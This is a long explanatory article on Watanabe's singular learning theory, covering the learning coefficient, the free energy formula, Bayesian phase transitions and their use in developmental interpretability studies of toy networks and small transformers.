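# Watanabe's theory of phase transitions in Bayesian singular learning

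## Singular models and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed at the Tokyo Institute of Technology from the late 1990s on. It describes Bayesian inference in models where different parameter values can give the same predictions, such as neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how complex a model is near its best-fitting parameters. The theory implies that Bayesian inference can jump from one region of parameter space to another as data accumulate. Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms in neural networks, and its collaborators use this result as the theoretical basis for their claim that networks develop in stages during training.

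### Parameters, posterior and free energy

Take a model that gives each possible observation x a probability p(x|w), where w is a list of d numbers, the parameters. In a neural network these are the weights. A prior φ(w) spreads probability over the parameters before any data arrive. Then come n data points X₁, …, Xₙ, drawn independently from a true distribution that nobody knows. The training loss of a parameter is the average of minus the log probability it gives to the data:

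Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w)

Squared error and cross-entropy, the two losses most common in machine learning, both fit this form. L(w), without the subscript, stands for the expected loss on fresh data from the same source. Bayes' rule combines prior and data into the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters once the data are in:

posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w))

A Bayesian predicts by averaging p(x|w) over this distribution. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, instead produces a single w. It starts from a random w and lowers the loss in small steps, each computed on a random batch of the data.

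The constant that makes the posterior sum to one matters in its own right. It is the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data, and minus its logarithm is the free energy:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

Statisticians compare models by their free energy, preferring lower values, because it rises as a model's prior puts more weight on parameters that predict the data badly.

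### Bowls and crosses

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small change of w in each direction, and it is positive definite when they respond in every direction. If a regular model can represent the distribution that generated the data, the expected loss has a single minimum, w₀, and is approximately quadratic near it. As the sample size n grows, the posterior narrows to a Gaussian around w₀ with a width proportional to 1/√n. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, likens this narrowing to a gradual increase of confidence.

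Every other model is singular. The tutorial *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* gives a small example. Its model mixes two bell curves of unit width, one fixed at 0 with weight 1 − a and one at μ with weight a, while the data come from a single bell curve at 0. The model matches the true distribution when a = 0, whatever μ is, and also when μ = 0, whatever a is. The optimal parameters therefore form a cross. Near its centre the loss exceeds its minimum by about a²μ²/2, so it is not bowl-shaped there. The posterior for a hundred data points, which the tutorial computes on a fine grid, is stretched along the arms of the cross.

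Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's function. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

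### Measuring complexity by volume

Curvature cannot measure the complexity of such a model, since in some directions there is none. Watanabe's theory measures volume. Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) for the amount by which a parameter falls short of the best one, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. The whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that near-optimal parameters stay plentiful as the tolerance tightens, so less precision goes into specifying one of them. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, put this in terms of information: when m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error.

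Two losses illustrate the definition, each with a uniform prior on w between −1 and 1. For K = w², the condition K < ε means |w| < √ε, so the share of the prior is ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. For K = w⁴, the condition means |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Both losses have one parameter, but w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and counts as half as complex.

The third loss, K = a²b², is the cross from the mixture model, and Levine (2026) uses it in *Math for AI Safety* to introduce the theory to mathematicians. Its near-optimal region, K < ε, is the set where |ab| < √ε. In the corner of the square where both parameters are positive, this region contains every b when a < √ε, and only b < √ε/a when a is larger. The two parts have total area √ε + √ε · log(1/√ε), or √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The other three corners each have the same area. For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For an ordinary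 bowl in two parameters, K = a² + b², the near-optimal region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1.

| Loss above its minimum | Share of the prior within ε | λ | m | Share at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1% |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% |
| a² + b² | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.008% |
| a²b² | ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% |

At that tolerance the cross holds about 700 times as many good parameters as the bowl with the same number of dimensions.

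In a regular model, λ is d/2, half the number of parameters. In a singular model, it is at most d/2 if the prior is positive at the optimum, and often far less. Murfet and colleagues therefore interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters. In the simplest singular models, 2λ is the number of parameter directions that change the predictions, but in general it need not be a whole number.

The learning coefficient λ also depends on the true distribution. If the mixture data come from two distinct components, with a = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, there is a single optimum, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1. The prior affects λ only if it is zero or infinite somewhere on the optimal set. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice built from the Fisher matrix, is zero at the singularities and raises λ to at least d/2.

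### The free energy formula

Watanabe's main theorem connects this geometry to the free energy:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ

The remainder Rₙ stays bounded in probability as n grows. The first term is the misfit of the best parameter, and the terms in λ and m penalize complexity. A rough argument explains the λ and m terms. Apart from the misfit term, the integral in the free energy weights each parameter by about exp(−nK(w)), which is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), the prior share of parameters with K below 1/n. Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives the terms λ log n and −(m − 1) log log n. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that this argument still holds near a singularity despite the randomness of the data.

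The theorem requires a closed and bounded parameter set, a well-behaved prior, and a log ratio f(x, w) = log [p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)] that is analytic in w, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point. The tanh function is analytic, but the ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (Watanabe, 2022) also defines λ for piecewise analytic losses, but this definition alone does not prove the whole formula for them.

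The other condition is called relatively finite variance. It requires a constant c such that the average of f² is at most c times the average of f, which is K(w). A parameter that nearly matches the best one on average must therefore also nearly match it on individual data points. According to Watanabe's review *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), the condition holds whenever the model can represent the truth exactly and whenever the optimum is regular. If the model is singular and cannot represent the truth exactly, the condition fails in general, and the free energy then follows a different law. A network trained on real text or images is presumably in this last group, so one cannot assume the condition holds.

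Watanabe's 1999 conference paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, established the λ log n − (m − 1) log log n law for the average free energy of models that contain the truth. The journal treatment, *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines*, followed in 2001. His book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) covers the free energy of an individual random data set, and a 2010 paper extended the result to cases where the model does not contain the truth, subject to the variance condition. His second book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, appeared in 2018.

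### How much the singularity saves

The theorem generalises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. The BIC gives every model a penalty of (d/2) log n, which assumes that the loss is always bowl-shaped around its minimum. With n = 1000 data points and d = 2 parameters, this penalty is 6.9. For the loss a²b², the correct penalty is ½ log 1000 − log log 1000 ≈ 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5.

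These figures omit the bounded remainder, which at this sample size is not negligible beside 1.5. Computing the integrals directly for the two toy losses without noise gives penalties of 7.1 for the bowl and 2.1 for the cross. The gap is still 5, so at equal fit the singular model gives the data a probability roughly 150 times higher. BIC does not account for this difference, and its error would be enormous for a network with millions of weights. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the low marginal likelihood BIC would predict for deep networks is an artefact of using the wrong formula.

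### Finding λ by resolving singularities

The volume is easy to compute for a loss like a²b², but the optimal set of a realistic model can cross itself and form cusps in complicated ways. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities handles such cases. It guarantees a change of coordinates w = g(u) after which K becomes, near each point, a product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) ⋯, up to a positive factor. The change of coordinates stretches volume unevenly, by a factor that is also a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) ⋯. Each coordinate contributes the ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ); λ is the smallest ratio anywhere on the optimal set, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach it at one point. The loss a²b² is already a product, with both k equal to 1 and both h equal to 0, so both ratios are 1/2 and m = 2. The bowl a² + b² needs one step, called a blow-up, which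 sets a = u₁ and b = u₁u₂. The loss becomes u₁²(1 + u₂²) and the stretching factor becomes |u₁|, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the result from the area of the disc.

In the 1999 paper, Watanabe analysed a small neural network, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), when the true function is zero. Its optimal parameters satisfy ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0, and the worst singularity is at the origin. Resolving it gives λ = 2/3 with m = 1, whereas a regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. With a thousand data points, the penalty is 4.6 instead of 13.8. Watanabe and others have since obtained learning coefficients for mixtures, matrix factorisations, Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks. Exact calculation is still laborious enough that two-parameter models were the subject of a new paper, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular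 Models* (August 2026).

### Generalisation, and its dependence on averaging

The learning coefficient also governs how well a Bayesian predicts new data. The expected loss on the next data point equals the expected increase in free energy from n points to n + 1. If the model can represent the truth, the misfit term grows by a fixed amount that no predictor can avoid, and λ log n grows by about λ/n. The expected generalisation error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the Bayesian prediction, is therefore about λ/n. At n = 1000, this is about 0.001 for the two-parameter bowl, and the leading term for the cross is half that.

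This result applies to the posterior average. The error from using only the most probable parameter, or the one that fits the data best, also shrinks like C/n, and in a regular model C equals λ. In a singular model, as Murfet and colleagues stress, C is generally larger. A low λ therefore doesn't guarantee a similarly low error for a network trained by SGD, which produces a single parameter.

All these statements hold in the limit of large n, and convergence can be slow. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) identifies this reliance on the limit as a limitation of Watanabe's theory and develops bounds for finite samples. In the mixture tutorial's example with a = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, the optimum is regular, so the posterior should eventually become a Gaussian around it. With 100 data points, the posterior is still spread along the line μ = 0, because the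 sample is too small to distinguish a small μ from zero.

The posterior at a given n can therefore depend on parameters that are not optimal, and describing the regions around them requires a local version of λ. Lau and colleagues choose a local minimum w* of the loss, draw a small ball around it, and measure how the volume of parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of L(w*) shrinks as ε decreases. The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which they also estimate in trained networks by sampling. Under similar conditions, restricting the free energy integral to the ball gives the same kind of expansion, with the loss at w* and the LLC in place of the global values. Two regions of one model can then differ in both loss and LLC, and the one with the lower loss may have the higher LLC.

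## Why the Bayesian posterior jumps from one region to another

When one region of a model has lower loss but another has a lower learning coefficient, the number of data points determines which region holds most of the posterior. Watanabe (2024) derives this result in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, using only the free energy formula and an inequality about sums.

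### Splitting the free energy by region

Write the prior as a sum of smooth, non-negative pieces, φ = φ₁ + … + φ_N, each of which is zero outside its own region of parameter space. The integral in the free energy then splits into N integrals, one per region:

Zₙₖ = ∫ φₖ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

The local free energy of region k, written Fₙₖ, is −log Zₙₖ. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−Fₙₖ), so a region whose local free energy is 1 lower than another's holds about 2.7 times as much of the posterior, and a difference of 10 makes the ratio about 22,000.

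Let wₖ be the parameter with the lowest expected loss in region k, and λₖ the learning coefficient there, computed with φₖ as the prior. Applied to one region, the free energy formula becomes

Fₙₖ = n L(wₖ) + λₖ log n + O(log log n)

The total Zₙ is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times as large. Taking minus the logarithm gives

minₖ Fₙₖ − log N ≤ Fₙ ≤ minₖ Fₙₖ

The number of regions is fixed, so log N does not grow with the data. The free energy of the whole model is therefore close to that of its best region:

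Fₙ = minₖ { n L(wₖ) + λₖ log n } + O(log log n)

Liam Carroll notes in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor* that the formula requires wₖ to lie in the interior of its region. In practice, each region therefore surrounds a local minimum of the loss, and researchers call it a phase. If every minimum were bowl-shaped, the phases would differ only in loss and in bounded terms. Differences in λ let a simpler phase with higher loss compete with a more complex one with lower loss.

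### The condition for a jump

Suppose most of the posterior lies in phase A and more data arrive. The misfit term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only like log n, so extra data give more and more weight to the difference in loss. Phase B can overtake A if it has the lower loss and the higher λ. (If both were lower, B would have dominated from the start.) Setting the two local free energies equal gives the critical sample size:

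n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

The left side increases once n exceeds e ≈ 2.7, so there is one relevant crossing. A Bayesian transition is a shift of most of the posterior from one phase to another. As n grows, each transition moves most of the posterior to a phase with lower loss and higher λ.

In an invented example, A has λ = 2, B has λ = 5, and A's loss is higher by 0.02. The right side of the equation is then 3/0.02 = 150, which gives a critical sample size of about 1,042. The table leaves out bounded terms and gives both free energies relative to n L_B.

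| Data points | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.0 | 25.1 | 170,000 to 1 for A |
| 500 | 22.4 | 31.1 | 5,700 to 1 for A |
| 1,042 | 34.7 | 34.7 | even |
| 2,000 | 55.2 | 38.0 | 29 million to 1 for B |

With more than two phases, some may never dominate the posterior. A third phase with λ = 4 would lie between A and B in complexity, but if its loss were 0.01 above B's, either A or B would have a lower free energy at every sample size. The posterior would concentrate on the third phase between A and B only if that phase's loss were within 0.0067 of B's.

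### How sharp the change is

In the example, the log odds for B rise from −3 to 3 between about 864 and 1,215 data points, so B's share of the posterior grows from 5% to 95%. The change is steep but continuous.

The posterior's jump resembles a first-order transition in physics, in which two separate states exchange places as the one with the lowest free energy. Water at atmospheric pressure boils at 100 °C because the free energies of liquid and vapour cross at that temperature. Boiling is abrupt because a kettle holds an enormous number of molecules, but a true discontinuity exists only in the limit of an infinite system. A larger gap in λ similarly makes the posterior's change more abrupt. If the gaps in λ and in loss were both a hundred times larger, the critical sample size would still be 1,042, but the change would take only three or four samples. Watanabe cautions that layered networks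 may have no infinite-size limit, because they are not homogeneous as many physical systems are.

The formula also describes an average over data sets. On any one data set, the training loss Lₙ replaces L, and chance differences between the two accumulate. If B matches the truth, A is close to it, and their losses differ by 0.02, the log probability ratio between them has a standard deviation of about 0.2 per data point. Over 1,042 points, the standard deviation of the summed ratio is about 6.5, enough to move the crossing by a few hundred samples in either direction. The critical sample size is therefore a rough guide to when a particular learner will switch.

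### Unlimited data, ties and constants

As n goes to infinity, the phase with the lowest loss always ends up with nearly all of the posterior. The learning coefficient then decides only between phases whose losses are exactly equal, and the smaller λ prevails. Carroll illustrates such a tie with a single parameter between −2 and 2, a uniform prior and the excess loss

K(w) = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴

The minima at −1 and 1 are both zero. Near −1 the curve is approximately 16(w + 1)², so λ = 1/2. Near 1 it is approximately 4(w − 1)⁴, so λ = 1/4, and this flatter minimum holds more of the posterior. Integrating the two approximations gives odds in its favour of about 9 to 1 for n = 100 and 29 to 1 for n = 10,000. A difference in λ alone changes the odds by a power of n, here n^(1/4), whereas a difference in loss changes them exponentially in n.

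Carroll then raises the flatter minimum slightly, so that it is no longer optimal. It still holds most of the posterior at small sample sizes but loses it as the sample grows. If the increase is 0.01 and the shapes stay the same, the equation for the critical sample size gives about 120, but the integrals give about 244. The difference comes from the bounded terms, which reflect the width of each minimum and the prior probability near it. These terms become irrelevant in the limit.

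The mixture tutorial, *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model*, simulates a transition of this kind. The model is the one from the previous section, with one bell curve fixed at 0 and another at μ with weight a. The data come from an equal mixture of bell curves at 0 and 1, which overlap heavily. The tutorial averages the prediction errors over 30 data sets for each of eight sample sizes between 5 and 640. Below 20 points, the errors are nearly those of a model whose two components coincide, for which λ = 0.15 under the chosen prior. Above 320 points, they match the regular case, where λ = 1. With a gap in λ of less than 1, the transition between these two patterns takes more than a tenfold increase in data.

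### Transitions caused by the prior

Like the sample size, a hyperparameter can move the posterior. A hyperparameter is a number, set before any data arrive, that fixes the form of the prior or the model. The standard example, which the tutorial adapts from Watanabe's 2018 book, is the same mixture with data from a single bell curve at 0. On one arm of the cross of optimal parameters, the surplus component has no weight (a = 0, with μ free), and on the other it lies exactly on top of the first component (μ = 0, with a free).

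The prior on the weight a is proportional to (a(1 − a))^(α−1), a Dirichlet distribution for two components. Near a = 0 it behaves like a^(α−1), which is infinite at zero if α < 1 and zero there if α > 1. The excess loss is about a²μ²/2, so each solution has its own learning coefficient:

- Near a = 0, with μ fixed at some other value, the loss is within ε of its minimum when a is below a multiple of √ε. The prior probability of such values is proportional to ε^(α/2), so λ = α/2.
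- Near μ = 0, with a fixed, the prior on μ is smooth and positive, so λ = 1/2, as for any bowl in one parameter.

At the point where the two lines cross, resolving the singularity adds the candidate (α + 1)/4. This is the average of the other two candidates, so it is never smaller than both, and λ = min(α/2, 1/2). The posterior concentrates on solutions that give the second component zero weight when α is below 1, and on solutions that make it identical to the first when α is above 1. Both kinds of solution fit perfectly, so the posterior switches between them only because they differ in complexity. Watanabe notes that the parameters in two such phases may be far apart.

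In the tutorial's simulations with 100 data points, a stays near zero and μ ranges widely at α = 0.2, and the reverse happens at α = 3. Close to α = 1 the preference is weak, because the odds between the two solutions scale like n^((1−α)/2). At α = 0.9 this factor is 1.3 for a hundred data points and only 2 for a million. Theory also predicts a kink in the expected generalisation error, which should rise in proportion to α up to α = 1 and then stay constant. The tutorial averages 20 data sets at each of ten values of α, which is too few to show the kink clearly.

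### Changing the true distribution

For a 2021 thesis, Carroll looked for phase transitions in small neural networks by varying the true distribution while keeping the model fixed. In the first experiment, both the model and the network that generated the data had two hidden ReLU units. Carroll rotated the weight vectors of the generating network's two units towards each other until a single unit could produce the same function. At each angle, Carroll ran four trials, drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior in each with a Markov chain method, and compared how many fell into each phase.

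As the true weights approached each other, most of the posterior moved from parameters that use both units to parameters with one unit switched off. The one-unit solution became dominant while it still fitted slightly worse than the two-unit solution, which the free energy formula allows. At the end of the rotation, both solutions fitted exactly, but almost no samples used two units.

The formula with λ does not strictly apply here because the ReLU is not analytic. But Watanabe has proved a bound on the free energy of such networks whose complexity term depends on the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the same function. That number is five for the one-unit solution and nine for the two-unit solution, which is consistent with the direction of the result. The prior may be a confounder because it was a normal distribution centred on zero and so favoured small weights.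 Carroll found the same preference with a wider prior, though the sampler then became unstable.

A second experiment used three hidden units, arranged so that reversing all the weight vectors left the function unchanged. Carroll then rescaled one true weight so that only one of the two arrangements could still match the true function. Once the mismatch was large enough, no posterior samples came from the other one. Carroll suspects that the two arrangements have the same λ when both fit exactly, and that lower-order terms determine which one dominates. If so, the leading terms of the free energy would not be enough to predict this.

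### Temperature

Changing how much weight the data receive can also move the posterior. The tempered posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−βn Lₙ(w)), where β is called the inverse temperature in physics. It is the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and approaches the prior as β approaches zero. In the volume argument behind the free energy formula, βn replaces n, so lowering β acts much like removing data. With 2,000 data points, phases A and B from the invented example would have equal free energy at β ≈ 0.52.

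In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026), Sean Plummer varied β in three kinds of singular model: a symmetric mixture of bell curves, a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, and a two-layer network with ten hidden units. For each, Plummer tracked one number that summarises the structure in use. For the network, this was the effective number of active units, which fell as β rose and redundant units dropped out. Its susceptibility, β times its posterior variance, peaked in the same range of β. Plummer interprets the peak as a point where configurations with different numbers of active units coexist.

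The averages changed smoothly in all three models, and a peak in susceptibility is not enough to establish that two phases are competing. For example, if a single parameter w has a normal prior and likelihood, both centred on zero, its posterior only narrows as β grows, yet β times the variance of w² rises and then falls. Plummer describes the experiments as illustrative and does not offer a full theory of these quantities.

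The companion paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2026), reports a case without a jump. Plummer fitted a two-component mixture to 200 data points, with true centres at −1 and 1, at seven values of β between 0.25 and 2. As β increased, fluctuations in the log-likelihood decreased steadily and the proportion of points assigned to each component settled gradually. Plummer concludes that the posterior stiffened continuously, with no phase transition. Changing a control such as β makes a singular model's posterior jump only if the free energies of two phases cross within the range studied.

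### Prediction, diagnosis and alignment

Watanabe warns that the region with the lowest free energy need not generalise best. Within a phase, the expected loss on the next data point is about L(wₖ) + λₖ/n. In the invented example, A and B have equal expected loss at n = 3/0.02 = 150, but equal free energy only at n = 1,042. Between those sample sizes, most of the posterior stays in A although B would predict better. At n = 500, the expected loss exceeds L_B by 0.024 in A and by only 0.010 in B.

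The delay arises because free energy is the total loss of a Bayesian who predicts the n data points one after another, so B's later gains must first offset its worse predictions on the early points. Choosing a prior by minimising free energy leads to a related discrepancy. In an example from Watanabe's 2022 paper on unknown information sources, for a regular model with one hyperparameter, the value that minimises free energy tends to 2 as data accumulate, while the value that minimises the cross-validation error, an estimate of the error on new data, tends to 4.

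Watanabe counts the jumps among three problems that singularities create for AI alignment, which he describes as AI working without deviating from its designer's intention. Another is that the parameters of a singular model have no unique meaning, so inspecting them cannot settle whether the model has learned what its designer intended. Treating all parameters that give the same predictions as a single point does not solve this, because the space around a singularity then generally becomes infinite-dimensional. The third problem is that nobody can base a prior for individual weights on knowledge of the world, since the weights have no unique meaning. Jeffreys' prior, which raises λ, is a poor substitute.

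Watanabe notes that even a huge data set is far from infinite relative to a deep network. The limit in which the posterior always favors the region with the lowest loss may therefore be out of reach, and more data can still move the posterior to another region. In a regular model, the posterior only narrows, so a sudden move would suggest that something had gone wrong, but in a singular model correct Bayesian inference can produce the same move. Watanabe concludes that this makes it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong, and he proposes no test to distinguish a fault from a transition.

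## The case that trained networks go through the same transitions

Watanabe's theorem describes the posterior, but people train large networks with SGD and never compute a posterior. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician formerly at the University of Melbourne and now at Timaeus, and his colleagues argue that the theorem is still informative about training because the posterior and SGD both depend on the loss. Each phase of the posterior surrounds a critical point of the expected loss, where the slope is zero in every direction. SGD also slows down near critical points, because the gradient that drives it is small there, and in nonlinear dynamics the critical points of a potential generally shape the paths through it. They conclude that the plateaus and sudden drops of a training run should reflect phases and transitions of the posterior.

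This idea led to developmental interpretability, a research programme that tries to understand networks by finding and explaining the stages in which their structure forms. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes its method as treating the optimiser's path as if it were Bayesian learning, using Watanabe's theory to predict stages, and testing the predictions on networks trained in the usual way.

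The programme is relevant to AI safety because a network's internal structure determines what it does with inputs unlike its training data, and therefore how safe it is, as Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They regard understanding how structure develops as necessary for safety but not sufficient. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues point to a practical advantage of the LLC. Other measures of hidden progress during training are specific to one task, and some require researchers to know beforehand what mechanism the network is learning. Researchers can use the LLC without that knowledge, so changes in it could help them decide when to look inside a model, although they would still have to work out what had changed. *Towards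 Spectroscopy* (2026) describes the more ambitious aim of calculating what changes to the training data would produce a desired internal structure.

### Pentagons and hexagons

The founding experiment is reported in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, October 2023). It used a small network that other researchers had introduced a year earlier to show how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network takes in six numbers, compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its output for an input x is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Each input has one non-zero entry, in a random position and with a random size between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

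The six columns of W are vectors in a plane, one for each feature. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points at which the tips of these vectors form a regular polygon. The network represents all six features at the hexagon and only five at the pentagon.

In these two cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss rises in the other 17 directions and λ = 8.5. At the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also move without affecting the loss. That removes three more directions, leaving 14, so λ = 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.06874 and the hexagon's is 0.04819.

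With these values, the equation for the critical sample size from the previous section gives about 445. Chen and colleagues also included one of the bounded terms, the contribution of the prior. Theirs was a normal distribution centred on zero, which penalises the hexagon for its longer arrows and more negative biases. This adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's, and the condition for a tie becomes

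0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The solution is n = 601. To test the prediction, they sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain method, with ten data sets at each sample size and 3,000 samples kept per data set. They sorted the samples by how many corners the outline of the arrows had and how many biases were positive. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 data points.

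The match is close, but the loss values above leave out a factor of one half that the paper's printed probability model applies to the squared error. If the sampler used the printed model, the formula would predict a jump near 1,300 instead. Below 400 data points the sorting becomes unreliable, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison there.

### Estimating the LLC by noisy sampling

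Exact values of λ are available for only a few critical points, even in the toy model. To follow complexity during training, researchers use an estimator that Lau and colleagues devised. It perturbs a trained parameter w* at random and measures how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂(w*) = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)], with β = 1/log n

The samples come from the tempered posterior, multiplied by a Gaussian factor that keeps them close to w*. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each update combines a gradient step on a random batch of data, a pull back towards w* and random noise.

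This works because the volume law implies that, near w*, the density of parameters at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The tempered posterior multiplies this density by exp(−nβε). The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. This argument ignores the logarithmic factor in the volume law and the effect of the Gaussian factor.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers and whose exact learning coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks, the exact values are unknown, so they rely only on comparisons between models in similar conditions.

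Another difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards w* was strong enough. They leave the theoretical explanation to future work.

### Training the toy model

Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network with SGD on 1,000 data points, in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run near a four-sided critical point so that it would soon pass through other critical points with high loss. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly. On each plateau, the weights matched a critical point they had classified. In the main example, the network moved from one four-sided figure to another and then to the pentagon. The estimated LLC rose each time the loss fell,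 a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

Chen and colleagues plot seven more runs in the appendix. They report that these are all the runs from 30 random seeds that had a transition, so most runs had none. They also started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. These runs also had plateaus at the losses of known critical points, and the points with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs. The estimates for the most degenerate points were negative, which a true LLC cannot be, but Chen and colleagues consider the ordering correct.

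Chen and colleagues call a move from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another during SGD training a dynamical transition. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that every dynamical transition has a Bayesian transition between the same two phases. The converse need not hold, because the two phases of a Bayesian transition may be too far apart for SGD to move between them, or the loss barrier between them may be too high. The jump from pentagon to hexagon may be such a case, since they never saw it during SGD.

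They did see eight other dynamical transitions. For six of these, the free energy curves of the two phases cross as n grows, which suggests a Bayesian transition. The other two were inconclusive because the crossing would come at so few data points that small errors in λ or in the bounded terms could remove it.

The evidence for these six Bayesian transitions comes from the formula, not from sampling. By the formula, the change from a four-sided figure to the pentagon happens at about 380 data points, where the sorting of posterior samples is already doubtful. Chen and colleagues also count a transition whenever two phases swap ranks, even if a third phase holds most of the posterior. One of the six goes from the pentagon to a variant with a positive sixth bias. By the formula, these two swap near 1,600 data points, when the hexagon already has almost all of the posterior. The experiment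 therefore shows that both processes move among the same family of critical points and tend towards lower loss and higher complexity, but it does not clearly show the same transition happening in both.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One network was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, in which it saw a series of example pairs (x, y) from an unknown linear rule and had to predict y for the next x. They estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve levelled off. They set these boundaries before checking whether anything in the network had changed between them.

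| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and begins to use position |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
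| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs as many weights shrink to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues and spreads to earlier layers |

An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After the fourth stage, for example, the language model was better at completing the name "Dursley" when the name had already appeared in the passage. Each network also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

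The stages are fairly robust. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared with each of five random seeds, but the boundaries depend on how much one smooths the LLC curve and how flat it must be to count as level. Standard measures of curvature did not reveal three of the four boundaries in the regression model.

The LLC increased in the second regression stage, as in-context learning appeared, but decreased in the third language stage and in the third and fourth regression stages. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinking weights explain part of the decrease in the regression model, because the output no longer depends on many of the parameters. These decreases fit poorly with the analogy to the posterior, in which, to leading order, more data cause jumps only to phases with higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

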